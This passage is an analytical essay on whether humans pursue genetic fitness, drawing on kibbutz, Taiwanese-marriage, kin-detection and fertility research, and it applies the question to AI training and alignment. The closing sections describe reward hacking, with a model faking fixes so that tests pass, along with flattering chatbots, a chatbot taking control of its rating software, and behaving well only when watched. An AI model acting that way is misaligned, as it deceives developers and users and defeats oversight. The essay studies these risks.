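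*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) compares these interviews with a 2012 survey by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel of 49 people raised on kibbutzim. The longer men had lived with a female peer, the less appealing they found the idea of sex with her, as Westermarck would predict, but women showed the opposite pattern. Participants also rated how wrong various acts were on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), giving an average of 3.8 to sex between a brother and sister and 8.9 to sex between two kibbutz classmates. Kibbutz children had spent far more time with their classmates than with their siblings, so time together can't be the whole explanation. Knowing who is a sibling and the taboo on incest evidently matter too.

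In northern Taiwan, families sometimes adopted a baby girl, raised her with their son and later had the two marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied more than 14,000 marriages, comparing these "minor" marriages with "major" ones, in which the couple first met on their wedding day. This was a better test than the kibbutzim in one respect, because the parents wanted the couple to marry. As Shor and Simchai report, major marriages produced 25 per cent more children, and minor marriages were two and a half times as likely to end in divorce. The younger the girl was at adoption, the fewer children she later had and the more likely she was to divorce, especially if she had arrived before the age of three.

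Other explanations are possible. Families often treated adopted girls harshly, and neighbours looked down on minor marriages. The couple might also have thought of each other as brother and sister until shortly before the marriage, so that consummating it felt like breaking the incest taboo. Low status doesn't easily explain why the girl's age at adoption mattered, but the other two explanations could, since a girl adopted earlier would have suffered mistreatment for longer and had more time to think of the boy as a brother. Growing up together seems to have reduced attraction, or at least reproduction, but minor marriages still produced more than four children on average.

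A smaller study by Justine McCabe helps separate childhood closeness from genetic relatedness. In a Lebanese village, men often married a daughter of their father's brother, and many of these couples had grown up together. According to McCabe's abstract, also on PsychTable, couples in these marriages had fewer children and divorced more often than other married first cousins. Since both groups were first cousins, closer relatedness is unlikely to explain the difference. However, McCabe studied only one village and, like Wolf, measured desire indirectly.

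### When the cue and the belief disagree

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind estimates how closely related a familiar person is and uses this estimate to guide both generosity and sexual aversion. One cue is seeing one's own mother care for the person as a newborn. Only an older sibling can see this, so a younger sibling has to rely on how long the two lived together while growing up.

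Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people, mostly around 20 years old. They asked some participants how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them, and combined the answers into an altruism score. Others rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked a list of wrongs that included incest between people they didn't know. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the number of years the siblings had lived together. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

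| Measure | Had not seen mother caring for the newborn sibling | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling (ranked) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sex with the sibling (rated, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Seeing one's mother with a baby sibling was the better cue, and years of living together mattered only for people who hadn't seen this. People who had seen it scored high on altruism however long they had lived with the sibling, while the others needed about 14 to 18 years together to reach the same level. Time together was not correlated with generosity in general, which counts against the idea that close families produce kinder people. Six later studies, with participants from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, again found that both cues predicted altruism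 towards siblings. Seeing a father care for the newborn made no difference.

The researchers then looked at cases where the cue conflicts with what a person believes. Some participants had older step- or adoptive siblings, whom they knew to be unrelated. Even so, among 22 such pairs, people who had lived with the sibling for longer were more altruistic toward that sibling (correlation 0.38), and among 16 pairs, men who had lived with the sibling for longer were more disgusted by the idea of sex with her (0.47). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the cue "trumps" belief.

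That conclusion is too strong. The samples are tiny, and both results are statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in the direction they predicted. A two-sided test would put both just short of the usual threshold. The comparison also includes only people who believed they were unrelated to the sibling, so it can show that the cue has an effect but not that belief has none. In the larger sample of people with older siblings, years together predicted sexual aversion after the researchers adjusted for belief, while belief added nothing. But belief still predicted altruism after they adjusted for years together (0.29), while years together had only a weak and uncertain effect on altruism after they adjusted for belief (0.12).

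It is also hard to separate belief from the better cue, because the researchers counted someone as having seen their mother with the newborn only if the person was certain that the two siblings shared a mother. Among older siblings, this combined measure predicted altruism better than its parts did. But the researchers inferred what these people had seen from when the siblings lived together, rather than asking whether they remembered it.

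So people seem to use both cues and beliefs, and the balance may differ between sex and generosity. Neither result suggests that they are pursuing fitness. A fitness maximiser who learned that his brother was adopted would help him only as much as an equally useful friend, and having lived together for longer would not make him more willing to donate a kidney. People who respond to belief need not have fitness in mind either, because "he is my brother" gives most people a reason to help, even if they know nothing about genes.

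### Do animals know where babies come from?

An animal can mate in order to have offspring only if it knows that mating leads to birth. In Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come from*, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth writes that there is no literature on whether animals understand reproduction. Her main example is Koko, a captive gorilla who had learned some signs. A keeper showed Koko four ways she might become a mother, and Koko pointed to the one in which two females would join the group and have babies with her male companion. The keeper took this as a choice, but other films show Koko tapping symbols on a notepad whenever someone presents them, whether or not she knows the correct sign.

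Dunsworth argues indirectly, from what apes can do in other experiments. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli trained chimpanzees to sort objects by how hard they were to lift. When the chimpanzees then had to sort objects without lifting them, they did no better than chance. This suggests that they had learned how lifting feels without forming an idea of weight as an unseen cause. Conception is also unseen, and birth follows many months later. Researchers have observed apes planning only a few days ahead at most, as when a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo hid stones to throw at visitors. Even if an ape worked out that mating leads to birth, it would have no language to tell the others.

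Behaviour that looks like knowledge of paternity can have a simpler explanation. A male gorilla who takes over a group often kills infants fathered by his predecessor and later spares his own. He could do this without knowing which are his, if familiarity or hormonal changes made him less aggressive by the time his own were born.

Dunsworth thinks that apes who understood reproduction would behave quite differently. Females who wanted to avoid pregnancy might hide when they were fertile, males might stay with a mate until she gave birth, and parents might take an interest in whom their grown offspring mated with. The last of these isn't a reliable sign, since bonobo mothers already help their grown sons get close to fertile females, and they could do so without foreseeing grandchildren. Her case still makes such knowledge unlikely in apes, and by extension in animals less able to reason about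 causes, but it can't replace a direct test, which nobody seems to have carried out.

If she is right, the intentional reading is false of mating in every species but ours. An ape can want sex, and a mother can want her infant to be safe, but she can't have mated for the sake of an infant she didn't expect. She is even less able to aim at inclusive fitness. Humans know where babies come from, and have built families, inheritance and much of their law around that knowledge. They can aim at having descendants, so if they don't, the reason can't be ignorance like the warbler's.

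## What human reproduction shows

People in rich countries could feed more children than they have, so family size is an obvious place to look for evidence that they want fitness. Writers on every side of the dispute cite it. Demographers usually report the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at this year's rate for women of that age. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself.

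The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to Kurs' *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick use separate estimates and think the rate probably fell below replacement in 2026, for the first time in history. Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for the European Union in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, and rates below 1 in 16 Spanish regions. Japan's rate fell to 1.14 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. China had 5.63 births per thousand people that year, the lowest figure since records began in 1949, according to AFP's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026).

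Some of this drop comes from women postponing children, which lowers the rate even if they have just as many in the end. According to Anews' *US fertility rate fell to record low in 2025, extending long-term decline* (2026), nearly half of American women are childless at 30, compared with 18 per cent in the 1970s, but fertility has been rising among women in their thirties and forties. Some of those who are childless at 30 will catch up, but others will have waited too long.

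### Fewer children, more descendants?

A low birth rate doesn't by itself show that people fail to maximise their fitness. Mace explains in *When not to have another baby* that an animal that reproduced as fast as it could would not succeed in the real world. Two well-supported children might leave more descendants than six neglected ones.

The ornithologist David Lack applied this idea to birds, proposing that the number of eggs they lay is close to the number of chicks they can raise. He tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) review later research in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. In some species, broods of the natural size produce the most survivors, while in others larger broods do. Kestrels with enlarged broods raise more chicks that year but die sooner, which lowers the total they raise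 over their lifetimes.

The average number of surviving children doesn't show whether humans pursue fitness either. For most of our history the population hardly grew, so couples must have averaged only slightly more than two children who lived to reproduce, whether they were pursuing fitness, sex or comfort. A better test is whether, within one population, people with moderate-sized families end up with the most descendants.

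Nicholas Blurton Jones did a well-known study of birth spacing among the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari whose babies typically came about four years apart. Mothers carried small children on long trips to gather food, which was much harder with two born close together. He found that children born after short intervals were much more likely to die, and that four-year spacing gave mothers about as many surviving children as they could get. For example, a hypothetical woman with 20 fertile years who has a baby every two years would raise three children if three in ten survive. If she has one every four years and seven in ten survive, she would raise 3.5.

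Later studies of lifetime births among hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung, did not find the expected drop in child survival as births increased. Siblings also help one another, for example with food and childcare, which may make up for some of the resources they use. Among farmers, large families do lose a higher proportion of their children. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder count only one study in which the mothers with the most births had fewer surviving children than mothers with somewhat smaller families. In all the others, further births still increased the number of surviving children.

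Such comparisons can mislead in two directions. Healthy or wealthy parents may have more children and keep more of them alive, which hides how much a large family lowers each child's chance of survival. Parents who lose a baby may also have another to replace it, which makes large families look more dangerous for children than they are.

The disadvantage of having many children also varies with circumstances. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used parish registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Each additional birth added less to fitness among landless families, but not among landowners. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) found that in African surveys the disadvantage of a large family was relatively greater where fewer children died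 overall. If most children who die are killed by infections or droughts that parents can't do much about, having fewer children won't prevent many deaths.

Having more children can also leave each with less property to inherit. In a part of rural Ethiopia where men inherited land, those with more older brothers had smaller farms and less reproductive success, while siblings made little difference in families whose land the government had redistributed. Parents in societies like this more often favoured one son than limited how many they had, so they kept what Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder call "heirs and spares". The pre-industrial evidence therefore gives the as-if reading some support for birth spacing, which depends heavily on breastfeeding and the mother's nutrition, but much less support for the idea that couples chose the family size that was best for their fitness.

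### New Mexico and Sweden

For a long time, behavioural ecologists mostly assumed that people in industrial societies weren't maximising fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that this is partly why they studied these societies so little. Several theorists had nevertheless worked out how having fewer children could eventually lead to more descendants. A couple who made their two children rich might have more great-grandchildren than a poorer couple who had six children, if the wealth was passed down through the generations.

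In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used the family histories of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men with a moderate number of children have the most grandchildren. Instead, the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Children from large families got less education and earned less, but their fathers didn't have fewer grandchildren as a result.

The best test so far comes from Sweden. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, criticised the New Mexico sample as opportunistic and restricted to men. They followed 13,672 people of both sexes who were born in an Uppsala hospital between 1915 and 1929, along with all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. To estimate a person's fitness, they took each descendant, worked out how many more children that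 descendant could expect to have, multiplied this by relatedness and added up the results. For example, someone with three grandchildren who can each expect 1.6 more children, and two baby great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8, has an estimated fitness of

(3 × 1/4 × 1.6) + (2 × 1/8 × 1.8) = 1.65

Fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children and didn't level off even among the largest families, for people from both high- and low-status homes. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, and those who had any averaged 2.3, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

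Small families did improve their descendants' social position. People who grew up as one of seven or more children had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two, were less likely to go to university, and had lower incomes. The benefits of a small family were greatest where the parents already had a high social position, and some lasted three generations. But beyond the first generation, descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they didn't have more children.

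The advantage of a high social position fades quickly over the generations. Parents' social position explained 11.2 per cent of the variation in their children's education, 3.2 per cent in their grandchildren's and only 1.6 per cent in their great-grandchildren's. An advantage that shrinks like this is unlikely to make up for having half as many children to begin with. However, the study's records end in 2009, so they cannot rule out that a rich lineage might survive some future famine that wiped out its poorer neighbours.

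The date at which descendants are counted also matters because some lineages reproduce earlier than others. By 2009, people from low-status families had more great-grandchildren than people from high-status families with the same number of children, but only because their descendants had started having children earlier. If each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, starting early leaves fewer descendants in the long run. Over 150 years, a lineage that reproduces at 25 goes through six generations and shrinks to about 9 per cent of its original size, whereas one that reproduces at 30 goes through five and shrinks to about 13 per cent.

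The Swedish result has limits. The study is observational, so unusually healthy people may have had both more children and more fertile ones, although the researchers adjusted the comparisons between family backgrounds for several circumstances at birth. Sweden's generous welfare state may have protected children in large families. The measure also covers only a person's own descendants. Someone with two fewer children would have to help their siblings have four more than they otherwise would to make up the difference in inclusive fitness. Some childless aunts may have managed this, but probably too few to change the result.

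In *Examining the trade-offs between human fertility and longevity over three centuries*, Hsu, Posegga and colleagues (2021) studied genealogies of more than 185,000 Europeans born between 1601 and 1910 and found that people with more children died earlier. Dying earlier would lower these parents' fitness only if it reduced their number of descendants by more than the extra children increased it. In Sweden, parents with more children clearly had more descendants overall. A 2025 review, *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, still reports both views on whether small modern families lower fitness, but the multigenerational evidence favours the view that they do.

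The parents had all the knowledge this required. A couple in Uppsala in 1950 could easily have guessed that four children would give them more grandchildren than one would, even though they couldn't have estimated their fitness precisely.

### What parents seem to be pursuing instead

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, attribute small families to the kind of wealth people now have. Among foragers wealth was mostly food, and a better-fed woman conceived more easily, so wealth led to more children without anyone planning it. Money doesn't make the body more fertile in this way. People still want to acquire skills and pass them on to their children, and in a modern economy there is almost no limit to how much education they can buy. Parents therefore spend more on each child and have fewer. This would explain why wealth often goes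 with larger families in small-scale societies but frequently not in market economies, a contrast that *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* discusses.

Another possibility is that parents want to be nearly certain of raising at least one child to adulthood. Raising none is called *breeding failure*. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* follows about 2,000 Finnish mothers whose first births fell between the 1880s and the 1970s, and relates the decline in family size to the improving survival of children. In an earlier Finnish population, about 65 per cent of children reached the age of 15. If each child's survival were independent of the others', a mother would have needed five births to bring her risk of failure below 1 per cent, since 0.35 to the fifth power is about 0.005. If 99.5 per cent survive,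 one birth is enough. The same aim would therefore have led a woman to have five children in 1800 and one or two today.

The two explanations could both be right, and there are others. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder add that parents copy the families of prestigious people. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several hypotheses about how low fertility began, including a simple lag in adaptation, and classes the lag and Kaplan's account among those on which low fertility is not adaptive. In each explanation, parents pursue something that used to correlate with fitness, and the explanations differ only over what that is. Together they support the proxy reading much more strongly than they support any particular proxy.

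### Limiting births before the pill

European families began shrinking well before the contraceptive pill. Kaplan and colleagues date the fall in family size to the early nineteenth century in France and to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe. So the many accounts that date the separation of human behaviour from fitness to modern contraception can't be entirely right.

The infanticide among foragers that Sotala cites is older still. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births, or 38 per cent. The Ache of Paraguay killed about one child in five, and the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed only three children per family. A survey of several foraging societies found that people were more willing to kill infants where it was harder to carry more than one small child between camps.

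These practices show that limiting births is old, but not that it lowered fitness in the past. Ayoreo women often had several brief affairs before settling with a partner, and many of the babies they buried were born during that time, when no father would help to feed them. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that Ache children who had lost a parent were especially likely to be killed. People other than the parents often made that decision, so these killings are weak evidence of how many children parents wanted.

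Suppose a mother with a two-year-old gives birth again too soon. The baby has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, and caring for it would reduce the older child's chance from 80 to 40 per cent. If she keeps both, she can expect to raise 0.7 children. If she abandons the baby, she can expect to raise 0.8, and she can conceive again sooner. A fitness maximiser would therefore abandon the baby, terrible as that is. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often real cases resembled them. But the example shows how a forager could increase her fitness by refusing a child, which a well-off couple in Uppsala could hardly have done.

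Sotala is therefore right that contraception didn't create the habit of weighing children against other concerns. But foragers often gave up a child who would probably have died or who endangered another child, whereas most of the children parents now forgo would almost certainly have grown up.

### How many children people want

Birth rates understate how many children people would like. Kaplan and colleagues argue that educated Americans tend to aim for two, but delay having children while they study, establish a career and look for a suitable partner, and some find that they can no longer conceive. Effective contraception prevents unplanned births that would have made up the difference. The average therefore falls below two, although many people wanted exactly two.

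Only a minority of people prefer to be childless. Sotala cites a 2022 poll in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. He infers that the other 78 per cent have or want them, although some may have been undecided. Either way, many people want children, but extremely few want as many as possible. In the Swedish cohort, fitness kept rising with every child, so if people had wanted fitness, their ideal family would have had many more than two children.

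The expense of raising children doesn't seem to fully explain low fertility. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, and its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025 (IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). With fewer than 30,000 births a year, that is more than S$230,000 per birth, although presumably much of the money helps families who already have children. A child may still cost parents more than the state offers, but a fitness maximiser would consider the difference worth paying, since it would have little else to spend money on.

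### Genes, resemblance or family?

Many infertile couples go through repeated treatment to have a child related to both of them before they consider a donor or adoption. This is some of the best evidence that people care about genetic descent, but the comparison with adoption exaggerates how much they care, because adoptive parents also miss the pregnancy and often the first months, and they need official approval. Egg donation is a better comparison, since the woman goes through pregnancy and has a newborn but no genetic tie to the child. Women usually try with their own eggs first, so the tie seems to matter to them, but many then accept a donor's, so they evidently care about other things too.

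A couple's choice of sperm donor helps show why the man wants a child. If he wanted to spread his genes, his brother would be an excellent donor, because the child would be related to him by 1/4, half as closely as a child of his own. If he wanted a child who looked like him, a stranger with similar hair and eyes might do as well. If he mainly wanted to be a father, he might prefer the stranger, because family life could be awkward if the child's uncle were also the biological father. A man who turns down a willing brother for this reason is giving family life priority over spreading his genes.

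Sperm and egg donors are the opposite case, since they can have genetic children without any family life. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It* that sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, and that people compete much harder for prestigious jobs than for the chance to donate. They add that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

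Donating sperm is harder than this suggests. One reader who looked into it reported that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, that customers pass over many accepted donors, and that abstinence rules can make it harder to find a partner. But if one applicant in 20 succeeds and a successful donor has ten children, each application produces half a child on average, and the donor doesn't have to raise any of them. Applying would therefore still be worthwhile for a fitness maximiser, yet most men have never had their sperm tested.

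Sperm donors often mention money or a wish to help childless people, and some like the thought of having descendants. A few donors have very large numbers of children. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutchman who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating. His lawyer said he wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise conceive, though the court found he had misled parents about how many children he had. His fitness must be among the highest of anyone alive, and the as-if reading fits him better than almost anybody. Yet we can't tell from the number of his children whether he wanted his genes to spread, enjoyed being needed or liked breaking a record.

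People do prefer genetic children, but most give up that preference fairly readily when it conflicts with having a family, and hardly anyone tries to have genetic children they won't raise. They seem to want a child of their own to bring up, preferably one who resembles them. That desire is closer to caring about fitness than a taste for sugar is, and some people may also value the genetic link for itself.

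### Is selection strengthening the wish for children?

Before reliable contraception, people who liked sex had children whether or not they wanted them. Now wanting children has more influence on who has them, so selection could begin to favour a stronger desire for children, but only if differences in that desire are partly heritable.

A simple model shows how much depends on inheritance. Suppose that 10 per cent of women strongly want children and have three on average, while the rest have 1.5. In one version, every daughter takes after her mother. In the other, 60 per cent of the daughters of women with the strong wish share it, as do about 4 per cent of other women's daughters. (With equal family sizes, these percentages would keep the share of women with the strong wish at 10 per cent.)

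| Generation | Share with strong wish, full inheritance | Average children | Share with strong wish, partial inheritance | Average children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 1.65 | 10% | 1.65 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.77 | 15% | 1.72 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.96 | 19% | 1.78 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.46 | 24% | 1.87 |
| Long run | 100% | 3.00 | 30% | 1.95 |

Fertility passes the replacement rate within about three generations with full inheritance, but never with partial inheritance, because the strong wish is lost among daughters nearly as fast as large families spread it. More realistic simulations, based on the demography of England and Wales from 1750 to 2050, also show that even modest correlations between mothers' and daughters' fertility can substantially increase population growth.

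Families pass on fertility, but not only through genes. *Matrilineal Fertility Inheritance Detected in Hunter–Gatherer Populations* infers from the shape of maternal DNA family trees that daughters of fertile mothers tended to be fertile themselves. It suggests that people from large families may have had more children because they had more relatives to help them, rather than because of their genes.

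Pedigrees can separate the two causes better. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* analyses a pre-industrial Finnish population in which people had between 0 and 62 grandchildren. Ages at first and last reproduction were partly heritable and had strong genetic correlations with fitness. But these people had little contraception, and the genetic variants that influenced those ages may have affected health or age at marriage more than any wish for children.

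Researchers have found selection in modern populations, but little sign of a desire for descendants. Goodman and colleagues report that selection for having a first child earlier is among the most consistent findings. They also mention a study of American women in which selection favoured shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that Icelanders with more of the gene variants associated with long schooling had children later and had fewer of them. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, a score based on these variants fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Some of this selection may be acting on patience or an interest in books rather than on a desire for descendants.

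*Current global status of male reproductive health* notes that assisted conception can help variants that reduce fertility persist in the population. Because it helps people who want children badly enough to undergo treatment, it could favour both a stronger wish for children and a weaker ability to conceive them.

Selection would also strengthen the wish for children only if the same genetic variants kept leading to larger families for many generations, and the reasons for having children have changed several times since 1800. If this did happen, it would probably produce people who love babies, start having children early and enjoy large families. They would have more descendants than we do, but they still might not care how closely related those descendants were to them.

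## What the human case shows about trained AI systems

AI developers also use a process that keeps what works. A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called *weights*. Developers give it a task, score its output and change each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this procedure, called *gradient descent*, many times. Nobody writes the system's goals into it or can yet reliably identify them by examining the weights.

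Many alignment researchers therefore treat human evolution as a warning. Selection kept gene variants that raised inclusive fitness, yet the people it produced want food, sex and thriving children. Training similarly keeps changes to the weights that raise a score, so the resulting system may want neither a high score nor what its developers hoped the score would measure. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that optimising "even on a very exact, very simple loss function" (a measure of error) doesn't produce a mind that pursues it. He adds that humans are the only case we know about.

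*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses squirrels to illustrate how this could happen. Their ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel could plan for one, so selection gave them a crude but effective urge to hoard nuts. A few studies suggest that squirrels leave more than 70 per cent of what they hide unrecovered. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent also to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves the score at the time. They think chatbots that flatter their users, even users who are losing touch with reality, have acquired something like the squirrel's urge.

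One example is enough to prove that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only this point. How likely AI training is to do the same, and how far what the system wants would be from what training selected for, depend on how closely training resembles evolution.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Soares complained in 2022 that people who disputed his view of human beings were often arguing about something else. He separated three claims:

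- Humans do not literally optimise for inclusive fitness, and regularly give some of it up for other things they value.
- If an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
- Niceness is not something that minds naturally converge on, so AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe.

His imagined offers, in which people refuse to trade beauty or their lives for fitness, support only the claim about humans. The claim about the future is conditional, and nothing about humans establishes that an AI would relate to goodness as humans relate to fitness. Showing that training will produce such an AI requires a separate argument, and most of the dispute over evolution is about that argument.

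Even if that condition is met, the bad future doesn't follow from human psychology alone. Soares expects it because goals that lead to the same behavior in ordinary conditions tend to lead to different behavior when pursued to extremes. For example, a chatbot might want approving ratings. As long as it can only answer questions, good answers win approval 80 per cent of the time and poor ones 30 per cent, so it gives good answers. If it gained control of the rating software, it could have 100 per cent approval whatever it said, and would no longer have a reason to answer well. Someone could accept this about the chatbot and still doubt that real AIs will gain so much control.

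The human case also has more optimistic readings. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala infers that AIs should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell counts humans as a success by evolution's measure.

Soares describes a common reply to his pessimism, which is that AIs might turn out to be nice for some of the same reasons humans did. An AI, on this view, will have limited computing power and will live among other intelligent agents who treat it better if they can trust it, and similar pressures helped to make humans fair and cooperative. He calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another occasion. Whether he is right doesn't depend on whether people want fitness. Evolution gave us a good deal of kindness without giving us a desire for fitness,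 so someone could accept everything Soares says about humans and still expect AIs to be kind, or think that humans do pursue fitness and still expect AIs to be ruthless.

### Evolution shaped the learner, and training shapes what it learns

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued in the most detail that the comparison between evolution and AI training leaves out a step. Selection changes genes, which specify how a brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding. A person's values then develop through a lifetime of learning. Pope argues that once we know someone's learning rules, reward circuits and surroundings, we can learn nothing more about what they will value from the pressures that shaped their ancestors. Gradient descent has no such intermediate stage, because it directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour.

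Pope therefore thinks that training resembles what happens inside one person's brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes researcher Steven Byrnes's similar view that the brain has a learning system and a mostly hardwired steering system that supplies its goals and rewards.

| | Natural selection | A person's learning | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes, and through them learning rules and reward circuits | Connections between neurons | Weights |
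| What drives the change | Reproduction compared with rivals | Rewards and errors of prediction | Scores and errors of prediction |
| How often | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second | After each batch of examples |

Pope (2023) gives the figure of twice a second in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and calls it conservative. At that rate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years, while selection adjusts the gene pool once. Selection cannot interrupt the process when one of those changes takes a person away from fitness, but developers can stop a training run, change the rewards and start again.

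Pope says that ancestral and modern humans are different training runs. A modern child is a new learner who eats ice cream and learns to want more of it because her reward circuits respond to the sugar and fat. On this view, the usual story about ice cream is misleading because it treats our ancestors' lives as training and modern life as the test, as though someone had trained a system on honey and then offered it ice cream. Two systems trained on different experiences will usually behave more differently from each other than a single system would in different circumstances, so comparing modern people with their ancestors exaggerates how unpredictably a single trained AI would behave.

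This is a good correction, but some of the relevant changes happened within one lifetime. A woman who was 30 when the contraceptive pill reached her town had already learned what she wanted, and she then used the pill to get it with fewer children. Pope could answer that nothing in her life had ever rewarded her for fitness as such, so her wants had not changed. That is right about her reward circuits, but it also implies that a learner can keep all its old wants in new conditions and stop producing the result that an outside process had selected it for.

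*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also by Pope, draws the lesson that developers shouldn't reward AIs for bad actions, but doesn't claim that this is easy. Suppose a model has to fix 100 faults in a program and can fix only 60. For each of the other 40, it can admit that it failed and score nothing, or write code that passes the tests without fixing the fault. If the tests miss nine in ten of these fakes, developers will unknowingly reward 36 of them, and a cheating model will score 96 while an honest one scores 60. To remove that advantage, developers would have to deduct at least nine points for each fake the tests catch.

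Pope observes that people's values have a lot in common with the things that have rewarded them. Someone who grew up loving dogs will not want a world without dogs, and probably wouldn't abolish them if given enormous power. But people don't simply want reward. Most would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible but also killed someone they love. Pope counts this as a mismatch between human values and the brain's own training signal.

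So his preferred comparison also leads to the proxy reading. A learner comes to care about dogs, friends and food, which went with reward, and mostly doesn't care about reward itself. But the comparison does change how predictable this result seems. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the example of a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest, who will very probably condemn it too. But a child also inherits circuits that make her care about other people's approval. A network trained on the same lessons lacks those circuits, so it may learn what the community condemns without coming to object to it.

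Pope adds that billions of people have each learned their values separately, while the human species evolved only once. Those billions of cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because people share nearly the same reward circuits. He once gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight of evidence and evolution 4 per cent, then moved much of that weight to results from machine learning.

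*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training with selective breeding instead. Like the moth breeder, a dog breeder has a purpose of her own. This comparison is more encouraging, because dogs are friendlier to people than wolves are. But a breeder can select only on what she sees. If some dogs bit children only when no adult was watching, she might think they were good-tempered and keep breeding them.

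Yudkowsky and Soares could drop the comparison with evolution and keep most of their case. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* pointed out a more abstract argument that doesn't mention evolution. A good training score shows that a complicated system did well, but not how, and systems that scored equally well in different ways may behave differently outside training. Evolution is one example of this general problem, and Pope's objection makes it a less typical one without solving the problem.

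### Learners that have the concept

Pope thinks our ancestors were almost bound not to care about inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it. An AI model trained on much of the internet does have some concept of what people want, and further training could strengthen its tendency to act on that concept.

This removes one obstacle, though most people's weak desire for grandchildren suggests that having a concept isn't enough. The model also has other concepts that could fit its training data. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* notes that training data often fail to distinguish "do what is genuinely helpful" from "do what makes people say you are helpful". In the example of the 100 faults, a model that wanted to repair the program and a model that wanted to pass the tests would behave identically on the 60 faults that both could fix. They would differ only on the other 40, where the model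 that wanted to pass the tests would score higher.

An AI system might understand what its developers want without caring about it. As Soares says, if evolution could shout that it had wanted us to stick to our genes, we wouldn't particularly care.

A model can represent the criterion used to select it and aim at that criterion, which no ancestral human could do. If "optimises for fitness" means intending to maximise fitness, it is false of almost every animal, but the matching claim about an AI could be true. That would be bad news for developers, who almost never want a high score for its own sake. A model that pursued its score would be doing exactly what selection rewards, as would a person who pursued fitness, but developers would much prefer a model that cared about solving the user's actual problem, even if that were only a "proxy" for the score.

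A system can also do well by a criterion without wanting to. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist objects that developers regularly succeed in training networks to do extremely specific tasks. That is true, and it supports the as-if reading in conditions like those of training. Pope, himself an optimist, gives a reason not to infer that the systems want to do well by the criterion. Language models predict text extremely well, but when told that they can influence their future training data, they don't simply choose the text that would be easiest to predict. Similarly, people's brains predict what they are about to see, but hardly anyone sits in a dark room to make the predictions easier.

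### Should direct evidence replace the analogy?

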